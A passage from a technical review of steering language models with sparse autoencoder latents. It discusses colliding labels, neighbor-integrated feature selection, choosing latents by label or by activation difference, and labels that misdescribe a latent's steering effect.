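| 5 | broken text about coffee | coffee | margarita |
| 10 | broken text | coffee | coffee |
| 20 | broken text | black coffee | coffee |
| 30 | broken text | broken text | coffee |
| 50 | broken text | broken text | coffee, then broken text |

Steering at strength 5 with different latents that share a label could produce nonsense, a choice of coffee or no visible change. Much of this difference may come from the latents' layers rather than from what they represent. Ronge and colleagues found that steering in early layers tends to cause chaotic output, while steering in late layers tends to have little effect. The latents in layers 19 and 29 both make the model choose coffee when each is steered at a suitable strength.

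A second opening showed a difference that the drink test had missed. The latent in layer 29 fires on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, which it normally continued with "coffin". When they steered with this latent at a strength of −20, the model wrote "casket" instead. Because the meaning stayed the same, this suggests that the latent affects a string of letters. The drink test couldn't have shown this because "coffee" begins with the same letters.

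Anyone checking whether a collision is harmless should therefore include prompts on which the latents might differ. Testing five latents at four steering strengths on ten prompts would take 200 short continuations, or 14,000 tokens at the length Ronge and colleagues used. Testing the 101 "plural nouns" latents the same way would take 4,040 continuations.

### Steering with split latents together

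Many steering methods use a hundred or more latents at once and ignore their labels. They score each latent by how much its activation differs between examples with and without the desired behavior, then use the top $k$. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, argue that this misses useful latents. When a concept has split into several latents, some may score highly while others rank too low to be selected.

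They first showed that the top-scoring set is not always the best. They kept the top 50 latents and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 51 to 150. In 32 attempts, some of these sets steered better than the original top 100. As they added more latents, success rose quickly at first and then leveled off or fell.

Their method, neighbor-integrated feature selection, works in four steps:

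1. Rank the latents with an existing score and keep the top $2k$ as a pool.
2. Take the highest-ranked latent and add it to the set, along with the latents in the pool whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. Continue down the ranking in the same way until the set has $k$ latents.
4. Reduce the strength of each added neighbor by multiplying it by its cosine similarity to the closest of the higher-ranked latents.

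Liu and colleagues tested this with four existing scores on three tasks. In the knowledge-conflict task, the model had to answer from a supplied text instead of its memory. In the sentiment task, it had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, and in the detoxification task, it had to avoid toxic continuations. The table gives the gain in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over the four scores.

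| Task | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge conflicts | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Sentiment | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Detoxification | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The success rate rose in 35 of the 36 comparisons, but usually by only a percentage point or two. For the two smaller models, 17 of the 24 gains passed a lenient significance test ($p < 0.1$). The largest gain, from 80.8 to 85.3 percent, was for detoxification on Llama 2. Using the same score on the same task with larger sets of latents made the model produce meaningless text, which can count as non-toxic. This gain therefore deserves more caution than the others, although fluency hardly changed at the set size that produced it.

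Liu and colleagues conclude that low-ranked neighbors can have about as much influence as the top-ranked latents, because some low-ranked latents have directions similar to that of a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the behavior. They didn't test this by steering with individual latents. In a separate detoxification test on Gemma 2 2B, replacing the neighbors with random latents from the pool lowered success by 2 to 6 points. This shows that the neighbors are more useful than random latents, but not that they are as useful as the top-ranked ones.

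The neighbors are also not very close. Among ten examples from the detoxification task, the cosine similarities range from 0.18 to 0.54, well below the 0.7 at which Zhang and Wang call latents redundant. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's activation space would rarely have a similarity above 0.1, so these similarities are larger than chance but mostly modest. They don't follow how close the labels are in meaning. A latent for "expressions of strong frustration or anger" has a similarity of only 0.20 to one for "profanity and strong negative emotions", while a latent for differing values in relationships has a similarity of 0.44 to one for technical errors in programming.

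The study therefore supports steering with several related latents at once, but it doesn't show that colliding labels were the problem.

### Choosing by label or by activation

*Qwen-Scope* describes two ways to find a latent for steering. One is to read the labels and choose a latent that seems to match the goal. The other is to collect examples with and without the target property and choose the latents whose average activation differs most:

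$$\Delta_i = \overline{f_i}(\text{with}) - \overline{f_i}(\text{without})$$

The second method doesn't use labels, so a collision can't affect which latent it selects. In one of *Qwen-Scope*'s case studies, a Qwen3 model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The researchers ranked latents by how strongly they fired on that single faulty answer, found a highly active latent for Chinese text, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't compare the two methods on the same task, so it can't show how much worse labels would do.

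Activation differences have their own weakness, since they pick up anything that separates the two sets of examples. If all the polite examples happen to be emails and the rude ones are forum posts, the top latent may respond to emails rather than politeness, and its label can reveal the mistake.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used both activations and labels when building classifiers from latents of Gemma 2 9B. They chose three tasks where the classifiers did poorly on test data that differed from the training data. For each task, they selected the eight latents with the largest activation differences, and OpenAI's o1 ranked these by how relevant their labels seemed. In a task about recognizing the phrase "living room", o1 ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last.

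Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUC on the changed test data by 0.024 and 0.052 for two of the three tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect classifier. For the third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the classifier needed all eight latents. Labels can therefore help remove irrelevant latents even when they are too vague to identify the best one. This is weak evidence of how often the approach works, since there were only three tasks, all chosen because the classifiers had failed.

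A sensible combination is to shortlist latents by label and choose among them by activation differences. If a search for "coffee" returns five similar labels, the user can run a few dozen texts, some about coffee and some not, and see which latent best separates the two groups. This resolves most harmful ties without rewriting any labels. But it still selects latents by when they fire, while a user who wants to steer cares about their effect. The random sets that beat the top 100 in Liu and colleagues' test suggest that activation differences are an imperfect guide to that effect.

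### When a shared label is harmless for steering

Whether a collision matters depends on the latents' effects and on how the user intervenes. If several latents have the same decoder direction $d$, adding or subtracting $\alpha d$ has the same result whichever latent the user picks, so a shared label does no harm.

Switching a latent off is different. It removes only that latent's own contribution, $f_i d$, and leaves the rest:

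$$h' = h - f_i\,d$$

If three such latents fire with strengths 4, 3 and 3, together they add $10d$. Switching off the first still leaves $6d$. A user who sees little change might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept. Here the shared label could even help the user find the other latents to switch off. Labels forced to differ might hide the fact that these latents are related.

Zhang and Wang's two determiner latents fire on different texts but have similar effects on the one word tested, so either might work for promoting that word. Switching off the latent for "the" would leave the one for possessives on, so a user would need to switch off both to remove their shared effect from all texts.

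When latents with the same label have different effects, the label can lead a user to choose the wrong intervention. The layer 29 coffee latent might pass a test on drinks and then change the wording of a funeral notice. In the layer 18 group, a user who picked latent 7546 to promote coffee would have promoted wine instead. These examples support both readings of collisions, since three of the five coffee latents in layer 18 were nearly interchangeable on the prompt tested and one was not. We can't tell from them which is more common, because Ronge and colleagues deliberately looked for problems.

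### When the label describes firing but not effect

Some labels are misleading even though no other latent shares them. Layer 16 has only one latent about tennis, labeled "mentions of tennis and related terms". Ronge and colleagues steered with it on the opening "My favorite sport is", which the model normally completes with baseball. The model completed it with soccer at strength 1 and tennis at strength 2. The change to soccer might be chance, but a collision can't explain it because the layer has no other tennis latent.

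The latent labeled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" is a clearer case. It fires on "Racing Pigeon", but when the researchers steered with it at strengths 2, 5 and 10 and asked for an example of a bird, the model answered "American Robin". A reader could correctly infer from the label that the latent responds to pigeons, but not which bird the steered model would name.

Labels can also be wrong about what a latent fires on. A latent in layer 18 has a label about the word "Morocco", but it also fires on words such as "morsel" and "morals". Steering with it changed the answer to a question about a North African country from Algeria to Morocco. Given the opening "My day starts", the steered model wrote "in the morning". The latent's steering effects are consistent with what it fires on, but the label is too narrow to describe either.

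These problems need different remedies:

| Problem | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Several latents fit the label | The coffee latents in layer 18 | A label that states how they differ |
| The label misdescribes what fires the latent | The "Morocco" latent that fires on "morsel" | More varied test texts |
| The latent's effect differs from what fires it | The pigeon latent that produces robins | A description based on steering |

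The last problem is unsurprising, since the standard pipeline uses only texts on which a latent fires. Ronge and colleagues cite a supporting result from Templeton and colleagues, who switched off latents one at a time and measured the change in the model's output. An estimate that used both how strongly a latent fired and its decoder direction predicted this change much better than firing strength alone.

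Neighbor-aware prompting would address only part of this. If the prompt includes texts from all five coffee latents, the explainer might detect that latent 7546 fires after "cup of" and write a label that no longer collides. The new label would make the latent easier to find, but users still couldn't tell from it that steering with the latent produces wine. To include that in the label, the explainer would need steered outputs or the tokens that the latent promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels based on promoted tokens matched steered text more often than labels based on example texts, but they didn't test whether people who used them chose better latents for steering.
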